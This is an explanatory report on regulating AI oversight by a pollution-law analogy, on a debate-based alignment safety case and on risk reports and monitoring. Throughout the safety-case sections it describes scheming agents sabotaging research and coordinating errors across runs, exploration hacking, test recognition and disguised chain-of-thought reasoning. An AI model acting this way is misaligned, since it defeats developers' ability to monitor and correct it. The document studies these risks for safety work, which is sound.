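If a regulator did have good operating data on critics, it could plant known faults in 1,000 code changes and measure how many a company's system approves. In a hypothetical case, the weaker model might approve 30% of the faulty changes alone and 22% with a critic, a gain in line with those Elasky and colleagues measured. The regulator could then set the limit at 25%. If a system's true rate is 22%, the margin of error on 1,000 faults is about 2.6 percentage points, so the system would fail by chance in only about one test in a hundred. A company could meet the limit with a critic, a better judge, human reviewers or something new. The regulator would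 also need a limit on how many sound changes the system rejects, because a system that approves nothing would otherwise pass.

### Reasons to borrow it

Under a law modelled on section 111, companies couldn't keep an expensive method out of the standard simply by not adopting it. If one company used a method successfully, the regulator could base a limit for all companies on it, and would have to publish its evidence and reasons. The standard would be a numerical limit, so companies could change methods. For example, the regulator could base the limit on a debate protocol that looked good in 2026, and companies could replace that protocol with something better in 2027.

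AI also avoids some of the difficulties of carbon capture. A critic needs no pipeline, and a company can install it in weeks if it has the computing capacity. Strict limits on new power stations encourage owners to keep old, dirty ones running. Strict limits on new AI models might likewise keep old ones in service, but this would matter less because an old model is usually less capable and so less able to cause a disaster.

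Where nobody can measure the quality of oversight, a regulator could borrow the exception in subsection (h) and prescribe a practice, such as having a separate model criticise every change to safety-critical code. The regulator would not have to claim to know how many faults remain. But companies would lose the freedom to choose another method, and the rule would make sense only if the regulator had other reasons to think the practice helps.

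### Reasons for doubt

A pound of sulphur dioxide is the same at every plant, but a planted fault can be easy or hard to find, so a company's score depends on who chose the faults. A public set of faults soon becomes training data, so the regulator would have to keep writing new ones of equal difficulty. Average scores can also mislead. A plant that slightly exceeds its limit does slightly more harm, but a single act of sabotage that an AI reviewer misses could matter more than thousands of faults it catches.

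Pollution control offers a precedent for one worry about AI, that a system might behave well only when it recognises a test. In 2015 EPA revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and switch on their full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas an AI model could learn to recognise tests without its developers intending it. Inspectors who looked only for fraud would then miss the problem.

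The slow pace of rulemaking is an equally serious problem. EPA proposed the last carbon capture rule in May 2023, adopted it eleven months later and gave plants until 2032 to comply. AI companies replace their leading models within months. By the time a court had reviewed a limit based on one generation of models, the companies would be selling another, and the oversight method might no longer work on it. A regulator could set the limit by a formula that it updates every few months, but the companies would then have less time to comment on the evidence. A court may object to that, as one did in *Portland Cement*.

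This legal model can also discourage companies from finding out what works, because demonstrating a method can lead to a requirement to use it. California ran into this problem with cars in the 1960s. A 1960 state law required exhaust controls on new cars once a state board had approved at least two devices. The car companies said they could not be ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 the board approved four devices from independent suppliers, and the companies then announced that they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the major manufacturers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls. They settled without admitting that they had conspired.

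In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003), a study of scrubber patents, David Popp found a subtler version of the same effect. While the law required new coal plants to install scrubbers with a fixed removal rate, inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur dioxide. In 1990 Congress introduced tradable permits, which rewarded plants for every extra ton removed, and newly patented designs then also improved removal. Companies under a fixed limit have a reason to meet it cheaply but little reason to show that they could do better.

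AI companies have more control over the evidence than the carmakers had. An outside team can buy access to a commercial model and add a critic to it, as an independent supplier could bolt a device onto an exhaust, but it can't retrain a frontier model by debate. Only the few companies that the rule would bind can demonstrate debate training at full scale. Google DeepMind published its debate training results when doing so was unlikely to lead to a legal requirement. If publishing made a requirement more likely, a company might keep the next such result private.

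American law contains two partial remedies. Section 111(j) lets EPA temporarily excuse a plant from the ordinary limit while it tries a promising technology not yet adequately demonstrated. Under the 2005 provision on federally assisted projects, a company's subsidised trial can't by itself create an obligation. An AI law could combine the two by exempting a company's own trial for a year or two and requiring access for independent testers in return. Competition may also help, because a company that already pays for good oversight gains if its rivals have to pay too. In *Essex Chemical*, the limit survived because of the owner's own readings, submitted during the public comment period.

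Rules based on technology also attract lobbying from people who profit from the technology. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued that producers of high-sulphur coal had joined environmentalists in supporting compulsory scrubbers because scrubbers removed the advantage of cleaner western coal. AI companies that sell monitoring models would have a similar interest in a rule that only an expensive monitor could satisfy.

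No AI law in force in the EU, California, New York or Illinois derives a numerical limit from the best demonstrated oversight method. No prominent proposal appears to copy section 111 either, although a less prominent one may. Steinhardt's essay on technology and governance draws on environmental history, but it recommends better measurement and cheaper evaluation rather than a legal test of this kind. The EU Code comes closest by requiring evaluation that is "at least state of the art", but it doesn't specify a number or a way to weigh cost. A US agency that tried to build such a regime on an older statute would probably face the objection that defeated the Clean Power Plan, so Congress would have to grant the power explicitly.

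## A safety case built on debate

Even without a legal limit of this kind, a developer could use an oversight method in a safety case for one of its systems. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt so far to build such a case on scalable oversight. Its four authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They call it a sketch because many of its details are hypothetical, and they don't think anyone could make the argument convincingly with current techniques. But it shows where a result about debate would fit in a safety case, and what else a developer would have to prove. Some developers may eventually need such an argument, because Google DeepMind had already committed to writing safety cases for future models that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed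 to writing similar documents.

### The research agent and the four claims

In the sketch, a company gives some of its AI research to an AI system that is slightly better at it than people. A typical task would take a person 5 to 15 days, and the company excludes questions that depend on values. One copy of the system gives the developers advice but can't run code. Another copy, the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It runs for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, can use the computers there in any way, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

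Buhl and colleagues concentrate on the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking data, running a misleading experiment or putting false claims in the paper. To show that it won't cause an unacceptable outcome, the developer has to defend four claims:

- Training has made the agent good at a debate game.
- An agent that plays this game well gives correct answers almost all the time.
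- The agent's error rate stays low while the company is using it.
- The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

Buhl and colleagues call an agent honest if its answers are correct. This differs from the everyday meaning, since a sincere mistake counts as dishonest and a true but misleading statement counts as honest.

### Why honesty should win, and how it can lose

During training, the developer rewards the two debaters according to the judge's verdicts. The debaters are at equilibrium when neither could increase its average reward by changing only its own behaviour. If an opponent can expose every false answer, a debater that lies could get more reward by telling the truth, so both are honest at equilibrium. The developer doesn't need to know the right answers for this to work.

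Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a person judge the end of every line of argument. They assume that this procedure would nearly always reach the truth, but it would be impractical to run. A debate follows only one of these lines. They borrow an analogy with the board game Go, where one game between strong players is good evidence of who is better, although it covers a tiny fraction of the possible moves. The analogy fails if the debaters can't find the weak points in each other's arguments.

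Beth Barnes found such a case in experiments at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, one of the sketch's authors, described them in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. People debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes fixed several weaknesses in the rules but got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could give an argument with so many parts that neither debater knew where the flaw was. The honest debater could say only that there must be one, and the dishonest debater would reply that anybody who knew of a flaw could point to it. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

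*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate obfuscation. A computer can quickly test whether a very large number is prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater, Alice, claims that the product of two huge primes is itself prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, runs the quick test and knows that she is wrong. But to say which range contains a factor, he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. Alice can't locate the flaw either, so she needs no more computing power than Bob to defeat him.

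### The prover-estimator protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. A round of their protocol works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
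4. The two debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach a question small enough for a person to judge.

Alice gains a reward proportional to the size of Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses the same amount if she is wrong. She can also earn rewards along the way by catching Bob in an inconsistency between one round and the next.

Suppose Alice's argument needs all 20 of its subclaims to be true, but exactly one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that one is false and that each has a 5% chance of being false. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is only 5 percentage points off and she earns very little.

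Unfortunately, Bob can do the same to an honest argument. If all 20 subclaims are true, he can still insist that one is false and be only 5 points off on each. The protocol can't tell the two cases apart, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be *stable*. If each subclaim's truth value changes with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion may change with probability at most

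$$\rho\,\epsilon$$

where $\rho$ measures how fragile the argument is. For 20 subclaims that must all be true, $\rho$ is 20. It is only 4 in the earlier example of the research literature, where two-thirds of the papers support the claim. An unstable argument makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because Alice loses and the company gets no answer. Even so, a company that got no answer to most of its research questions would have little reason to use debate.

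Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for a debate with *d* rounds. First, if Alice is honest and can find a stable argument whose subclaims she can answer, her expected reward is at least $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$, whatever Bob does. Second, whatever Alice's strategy, Bob has one that keeps her average reward roughly in proportion to how often she is right, so lying lowers that reward. Both guarantees have practical limits. With $\rho = 4$ and three rounds, the guaranteed reward is 1/256, on a scale where the final round is worth at most 1. The bound on Bob's computing also grows with $2^{3q}$, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. For nine subclaims that factor is about 134 million, although Bob might need much less in practice.

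The proof also doesn't provide a way to train Bob. It constructs his strategy through a series of corrections that each require the true answers, so nobody could run the construction. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, but a developer who had cited the preprint in a safety case would have relied on a faulty proof.

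The spot-checking protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. Bob calculates from the argument's structure how often to pick each subclaim, and he wins outright if the argument is too fragile. If the limit on $\rho$ is 4, he wins outright against the argument with 20 necessary subclaims. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, whereas in the earlier protocol Bob's winning strategy depended on Alice's. The guarantee also covers each question, rather than an average over many. Li and colleagues expect this kind of equilibrium to be much easier to reach in training, but they report no training experiment. The protocol still requires stable arguments.

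### Has the agent learned to play well?

To establish that the agent has become good at the game, a developer must first show that models of practical size could play it well. Buhl and colleagues would accept a proof of this, and the two protocols provide much of that proof. The developer must also show that training has converged. Diminishing returns from further training and answers that look roughly reasonable would be evidence of this.

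It is much harder to show that training has settled on the honest equilibrium instead of a worse one. Theorists can efficiently compute equilibria for games of this type when they are small enough to write out in a table, but a debate between neural networks is too large for that. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and Pfau helped found in 2026, acknowledges that nobody has a comparable guarantee for neural networks and that debate is useless if practical training can't reach its safe equilibria. Experimental evidence is mixed, since Kenton and colleagues' debate training worked only after a word limit stopped critics from exploiting the judge.

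Buhl and colleagues think the main obstacle is *exploration hacking*. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour the model tries. A debater might be able to make a strong objection to a certain kind of lie but never make it, so training would never reward it. The training curve would level off just as it does when a model has nothing left to learn. To rule this out, the developer needs an *exploration guarantee*, which is evidence that the model isn't passing up strategies that would get much more reward.

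Nobody knows how to obtain a robust one. Buhl and colleagues suggest several approaches, including training a second model to predict how much further exploration would help, and examining a model's internal workings to learn why it stopped improving. They also suggest freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob against her. If Alice's reward hardly falls, Bob has found no important weakness, which is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. But Bob could be holding back too, especially if the same model plays both roles.

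In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) have since made the worry more concrete by training models to resist reinforcement learning. The models resisted it on AI research tasks while still performing well on related tasks. This doesn't show that ordinary models do the same, though the team also found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they know enough about their training.

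### Does good play mean correct answers?

Even a perfectly trained debater may give wrong answers if the game rewards the wrong thing. The developer therefore has to show that the debate reaches the same result as the full tree of arguments, and that the full tree leads to the truth. Buhl and colleagues would accept a proof of the first point, which is where the work on obfuscated arguments fits in. Irving was cautious about that work in his 2026 interview, although he helped write the prover-estimator paper. "We don't have a good solution to this problem," he said, but he allowed that a different protocol might help.

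Whether the tree leads to the truth depends partly on whether research questions can be argued step by step. An experienced researcher may rightly sense that a project will fail without being able to say why, and a debate could miss such knowledge. A debater could also use a word in different senses in different branches, so that the whole argument is invalid even though each branch looks sound to a judge who sees only that branch. An older form of debate catches this by cross-examining the debaters about their other statements, but prover-estimator debate does not.

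The argument also depends on human judgment. Training needs more verdicts than people can give, so a model imitates the human judges. The developer has to show that the people make few systematic errors and that the model imitates them faithfully. Random mistakes matter less because they average out over training, but debaters can learn to exploit a consistent bias. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing the people in trial debates, checking their verdicts against known answers where these exist and for known biases elsewhere. They also suggest testing whether the model is capable of deliberately misrepresenting the judges. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and they don't know how low the error must be.

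Theoretical work has reduced how much human judgment debate needs, but it has not made that judgment more accurate. *Debate is efficient with your time* proves that for any problem debate can decide, the judge needs to inspect a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The proofs about honest debaters assume that the human verdict is correct.

Finally, the developer must show that the arguments in AI research are stable. Buhl and colleagues left this evidence blank in their diagram. No theorem can provide it, because it depends on how researchers argue in practice. Somebody would have to collect real research claims, break them into subclaims and measure how fragile they are.

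### Errors while the agent is in use

A model may behave differently once deployed, either because the tasks have changed or because it only pretended to be honest in training. The sketch therefore proposes that training continue during deployment. The developer would use debate to check everything the model does and retrain it on the results every *k* steps. The developer would have to show that it has set this up correctly and retrains often enough.

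Online training corrects errors only after they happen, so the setting must be one in which a few errors can't do much harm. If *h* is the most harm a single decision can do, and $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate that debate can't remove, then the total loss over *T* decisions is at most a constant times

$$h\,k\sqrt{T} + h\,\varepsilon'\,T$$

The first part comes from the delay before retraining, and the second from errors the reward never catches. If the company makes four times as many decisions, the first part doubles and the second quadruples. More frequent retraining reduces only the first.

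As a further check, a separately trained version of the model debates the finished paper *n* times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every debate. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate and the results were independent, it would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of passing five debates. But a paper that benefits from a consistent bias in the judge could pass all five as easily as one.

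To show that the remaining errors are tolerable, Buhl and colleagues divide the danger into sabotaged research, malicious code hidden in the agent's output, and the agent's escape from the datacentre. They work through only the first. The developer estimates how many bad actions the agent would need for successful sabotage and calculates whether the agent's error rate allows that many in one run. Suppose each run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1%, and sabotage needs 50 bad actions. A typical run would have about 10 errors, and if errors were random, a run would almost never reach 50.

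But a scheming agent wouldn't err at random. Over 100 runs, it could make 50 errors in each of 20 runs and none in the other 80, and its average error rate would still be 1%. Resetting the datacentre stops the agent from leaving notes for its next run. But every run uses the same underlying model, so the agent could follow the same rule in each one without communicating between runs, such as misbehaving only on a certain topic. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this coordination as a possible defeater, but their sketch doesn't resolve it.

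They also recognise that the agent could mislead people over a long period without stating anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) supports this concern with a mathematical model of debate in which small biases in each round can add up while the debater still wins.

Part of this argument is about the developer rather than the model. The calculation fails if the developer stops the online training to save money or skips a reset before a deadline. Buhl and colleagues suggest regular external verification, which a regulator could require without understanding the theory of debate.

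### From an accuracy figure to a decision to deploy

The experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which people's accuracy rose to 57.6% with debate, shows how far one result can carry this argument. It would count as a trial debate, so it bears on whether human judges make systematic errors. It is unusually relevant because many of the subjects started with a mistaken belief, and debate helped people overcome it. From there, the argument runs upward as follows:

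| Claim | What the developer needs besides the evidence or claim below it |
|---|---|
| People make few systematic errors as judges | An acceptable error level, and evidence that the result holds for research questions without known answers |
| The verdicts used in training are accurate | A model that imitates the human judges faithfully |
| The full tree of arguments leads to the truth | Questions that can be argued step by step, stable arguments, and no overlooked problem |
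| Good play means correct answers | Proof that the debate matches the full tree |
| The agent is nearly always correct in use | Training that reached good play, and online training that maintains it |
| The agent won't cause an unacceptable outcome | A setting that tolerates the remaining errors |
| The whole system is safe to deploy | A similar case for the copy that gives advice, and evidence that the two copies together add no risk |

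The result partly supports the claim in the first row, and six more steps separate that claim from a decision to deploy. Even the first step is weak, because an error rate of 42% is probably too high for any reasonable standard unless nearly all the errors are random. Carro and colleagues also found that highly confident verdicts were more reliable, so a developer might do better by using only those. But their judges read whole debates about general knowledge, whereas a judge in the sketch would rule on one small point at the end of a long chain. That task might be easier or harder, and finding out would require a new experiment.

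A larger version of the same experiment would strengthen only the first row. Kenton and colleagues' training result is partial evidence for the fifth row, that training can reach good play. The theorems by Brown-Cohen and Li and their colleagues mainly support the fourth. The proofs and the experiments also concern different games, since none of the experiments described earlier used prover-estimator debate or its successor. A developer therefore couldn't simply combine the two to claim that theory and practice agree.

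### Extending the argument since 2025

The argument fails if a single error could cause a disaster, even if everything else in it holds, because retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues admit that a single error probably could cause a disaster with the most dangerous systems. They think the sketch could be used for earlier systems that do safety research under tight restrictions. For more dangerous settings, they hope to apply debate to proposed actions before the agent carries them out, and to find methods that reveal when a model would behave differently outside training. Some assurance specialists also object to the general approach. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases for justifying systems after development instead of guiding safety work throughout a system's life.

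Work on the missing pieces is now well funded. Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. Resolution plans to study which equilibria training can reach, as well as approaches to alignment that don't involve debate. Irving, who leads Resolution, explained the broad portfolio in *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave the UK institute: "we don't have any single bet that is all that likely to work".

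## How much weight laboratory results can bear in a safety case

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and industries from car making to healthcare followed. Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, think AI researchers use the term without following much of the method.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* mainly criticizes the timing of AI safety cases. Engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and revise it until the system is retired. AI researchers usually write one to justify releasing a model that already exists. An aircraft is safe to fly because its designers made careful decisions for years, not because it didn't crash in testing. A comparable safety case for AI would cover decisions made before training, such as whether to use an architecture that performs better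 but reasons in a way people can't follow.

They also object that some AI safety cases cite evidence without arguing why it supports the claim being made. One template does this for the broad claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A developer would make the same mistake if it cited Carro and colleagues' result on short factual questions as evidence that people can supervise an AI researcher, without explaining why success at one task should carry over to the other.

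Assurance engineers use the term *paper safety* for a safety case that rubber-stamps a decision. Feakins and colleagues worry that this could happen in AI if nobody ties the safety case to the way a company manages risk throughout development. They acknowledge that the tests are rigorous, and they don't accuse AI researchers of aiming for paper safety.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because an engineer can calculate how a thicker spar will affect a wing, while an AI developer often learns the effect of a training decision only by testing the trained model. Tests will therefore probably matter more in AI than in aviation, even if developers follow the older method. The criticism also applies less to the debate argument than to most others, because the debate argument depends on how the developer trains the model.

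Still, the engineers' approach suggests a better use for laboratory results. A modest experiment may be enough to help a developer choose between two training methods, but it would do little to show that the finished system is safe.

### Safety cases or risk reports

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that researchers who write a safety case will slip into advocacy because they have to show that the model is safe. The pressure is greater if the company would go ahead whatever the safety case showed, because the document then serves mainly to make the company look good. He would rather have companies publish risk reports that collect the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees. Outside experts with no financial interest would review each report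 and check what the company had removed before publication.

Greenblatt also considers the reply that developers should bear the burden of proof. Scarce evidence suggests stopping if the company has to show that its model is safe, but carrying on if someone has to find compelling evidence of danger. A company can also avoid looking for evidence that would embarrass it. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof, but he expects companies to write bad safety cases and doubts that exposing them would lead to strong action. He would include a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

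Joshua Clymer thinks safety cases improve researchers' thinking. In *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, he says that working on them drew his attention to failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. He imagines a model that very occasionally turns against people and then shares with all its other copies the argument that persuaded it. But Clymer thinks risk reports are the better format for now, because safety cases take more work and it is harder to win political support for them.

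In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and her co-authors argue for using safety cases but concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners consider them effective. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog doubted that calling a safety case a risk report would change much of what researchers put in it.

The choice between a risk report and a safety case could still matter for oversight research. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic made no difference in two of their five pairings of models. A good risk report would include those two pairings, while a developer writing a safety case might cite only the three successes unless a reviewer knew to ask about the rest.

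### Looking for defeaters

Reviewers look for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or inference in a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that the air may be more turbulent higher up.

Motivated reasoning makes it hard for developers to find the defeaters in their own arguments. A short list of defeaters may mean that the argument is strong or that nobody looked very hard. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends explicitly assigning people inside and outside the company to find flaws. The developer then prioritizes the defeaters by how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve.

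Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and concluded that engineers document defeaters poorly, so later reviewers struggle to learn who raised a doubt and why it was dismissed. They propose a standard card that records this, along with the system version and the events that should make people reconsider. For a critic that checks AI-written code, the card could name both models in the experiment, so a developer who replaced either one would know that the result might no longer apply.

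### What 90% confidence adds up to

Some doubt will remain after the developer has dealt with every defeater it can. Barrett and colleagues express the developer's confidence as a probability and compare it to a weather forecaster's. A forecaster whose past predictions of sun were right 19 times out of 20 can have 95% confidence in the next one. In a safety case, the prediction is the claim that the system is safe, and the 95% is the confidence that the argument supports that claim.

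Suppose a developer is 90% confident in each of the four claims that make up the debate argument. The argument needs all four. If they are independent, the probability that they all hold is

$$0.9^4 = 0.656$$

or about 66%. But four claims about the same model are unlikely to be independent. If nobody knows how they depend on one another, the probability can be anywhere in the range

$$1 - (4 \times 0.1) = 0.6 \;\le\; P(\text{all four hold}) \;\le\; 0.9$$

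Confidence that all four claims hold is 60% if no two ever fail together, because the four 10% doubts add up, and 90% if they always fail together. A scheming model could make the claims nearly always fail together, because it might both hold back during training and misbehave in use. But this isn't reassuring, because the developer's 90% confidence in several of the individual claims is too high if it is wrong to think that its model isn't scheming.

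Barrett and colleagues tried this kind of calculation on a small part of a safety case arguing that a model can't give meaningful help with cyberattacks. Reaching 95% confidence in that part required 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. They got the same answer whether they multiplied the probabilities or added up the doubts, because doubts that small rarely overlap. They suspect developers would find such confidence very hard to achieve, especially in judgments about the future, and a complete safety case has many more components.

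The value of an experiment therefore depends on the rest of the argument. Suppose an experiment raises a developer's confidence in one of four independent claims from 50% to 90%. If the developer is already 90% confident in each of the other three, its confidence that all four hold rises from 36% to 66%. If it is only 50% confident in each of them, that figure rises from 6% to 11%. The debate argument, which nobody can yet make convincingly, is probably closer to the second example.

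A second, independent argument could help more. If each argument had a 66% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one was sound would be 88%. Barrett and colleagues suggest looking for such alternatives, but two arguments that rely on the same human judges would not be independent.

A system may be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed, but the acceptable risk may be tiny. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt suggests that a developer of very powerful AI might have to keep its total existential risk below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. If an argument had a 34% chance of being unsound, and the chance of catastrophe if it were unsound was 1%, that alone would contribute a risk of 0.34%, which is above that limit.

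All these calculations depend on credible starting probabilities. Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts so that others could repeat the estimates. But repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The team found confidence hard to quantify but thought that trying could improve a safety case.

### From the laboratory to a deployed system

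Much of the doubt about an oversight result comes from differences between the experiment and the system a company wants to use. The experiment probably used a weaker model. For example, one of the leading ideas from Wen and colleagues' study showed no clear gain when the team moved from small models to Anthropic's production system.

The experiment also used tasks whose answers experts already knew, and these may be easier to argue about than unsettled questions.

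As far as anyone knows, the models in these experiments weren't trying to subvert the test, even when experimenters told them to defend false answers. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, repeating the test wouldn't expose it.

Ordinary rare failures are also easy to miss. If a developer runs 10,000 independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that takes a million actions a day would fail about 300 times a day.

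A developer's own tests can miss common problems too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company let some staff use a model trained for long tasks, the model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new evaluations and added monitoring before it restored limited access. If a company's own evaluations can miss such failures, an outside experiment on a different model probably can as well.

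### Evidence that expires

A result can also stop being true when the developer changes the model. A recent example concerns the *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers monitor this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but the monitoring works only if models don't disguise their reasoning.

The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a test in which researchers told models to control their reasoning, for instance by keeping the word "chromosome" out of it while answering a genetics question. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time on long chains of thought. In the same study, more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made models worse at this. In March 2026, a developer could reasonably have cited these results as evidence that monitoring would keep working.

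In September, OpenAI said that the chain of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also found that monitoring generally becomes harder as models become more capable. The March result may still be correct, because it measured whether a model can change its reasoning on request, whereas monitorability is whether an observer can detect bad behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. Reasoning can become harder to interpret even if the model isn't deliberately hiding anything. But a safety case that had used the March result to support monitoring in general would have needed rewriting within six months.

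Suppose a developer is 90% confident in an oversight result, and each new model has a one-in-five chance of invalidating it. If nobody repeats the experiment, the developer should be only 72% confident after one new model and 46% confident after three. It therefore matters how easily an experiment can be repeated. A developer can rerun an automated test of a critic and a judge on every new model, but would find it much harder to recruit hundreds of people each time for a trial of human judgment.

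Some rules already account for this problem. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes what a model can do. In these reports, the company gives the AI Office its reasons for accepting the remaining risks.

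### What developers now write

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", partly because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not a model's later use. Developers would penalise models for exploiting flaws in training tasks and set thresholds for how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. Automated graders wouldn't see the chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach models to disguise it.

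IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case and that any one of them could veto the training run. This partly answers Greenblatt's concern that a bad safety case wouldn't stop anything, although all the managers would work for the company. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. It also said that OpenAI had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. The company will therefore sometimes stop, but no public evidence shows that a failed safety case was the reason.

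In early December, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared standards for the industry. According to InfoCom, companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each set level of capability, and the criteria for the first level would focus on monitorability. The levels would depend partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

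Anthropic has sketched arguments for a future model that might be able to undermine tests and monitoring. It has also published risk reports, which are closer to the format Greenblatt recommends. In the first, a 2025 pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic says that the argument from a lack of misalignment "almost works" for current models. He is fairly convinced that they have no hidden malign intentions, but he can't rule out that an unusual context will occasionally make a model act out of character, which is close to the kind of rare failure that worries Clymer.

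Companies that build products on frontier AI models need safety cases too. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a company that uses an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. The company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, but AI developers don't currently make these available to customers. They also warn that a well-written safety case is no longer good evidence that anybody understands the system, because AI can now produce coherent documents.

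No developer is publicly known to have based a safety case or risk report on a scalable oversight experiment, such as a test of debate. OpenAI's training guidelines may offer the best opportunity, because they deal with models that exploit their graders, the problem Kenton and colleagues studied. OpenAI would have to repeat the experiment with its own models and judges, since published studies of debate training have produced conflicting results.

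## How often policy documents cite AI research

Like developers, the people who write rules could find an oversight experiment themselves, and some of their documents might then cite it. Researchers can count such citations by the million to study whether research reaches policy, but the result depends heavily on which documents a database contains and which papers its software can recognise.

### What the database counts

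Most recent studies use Overton, a database launched in 2019. It collects public documents from governments, international bodies, think tanks and charities, and extracts their references (Szomszor and Adie, *Overton*, 2022). Overton defines a policy document broadly, as one written mainly for or by policymakers and published by an organisation focused on policy, so a think tank's report counts even if no official has read it.

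Laws are a small part of the collection. Overton doesn't exclude primary legislation or court cases, but it makes no special effort to track them. Tracking them more closely would add few citations, because legal texts usually contain none, as Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues point out in *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022). They describe how citations are lost between a scientific assessment and a law. The assessment may have tens of thousands of references, but the policy brief based on it often omits them. A government report then draws on the brief, and the law comes last. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, for example, refers to the state of the art without citing any research.

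Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined about 17.5 million documents held in the Overton policy database in June 2025. Overton's software found scholarly references in 7.7% of them. The share was 31.0% for think tanks and 20.9% for intergovernmental organisations, but 4.7% for governments, which published most of the documents. Documents on legal topics had the lowest share. Murat and colleagues suggest that officials may consult research without citing it, or that the software may miss some of their references.

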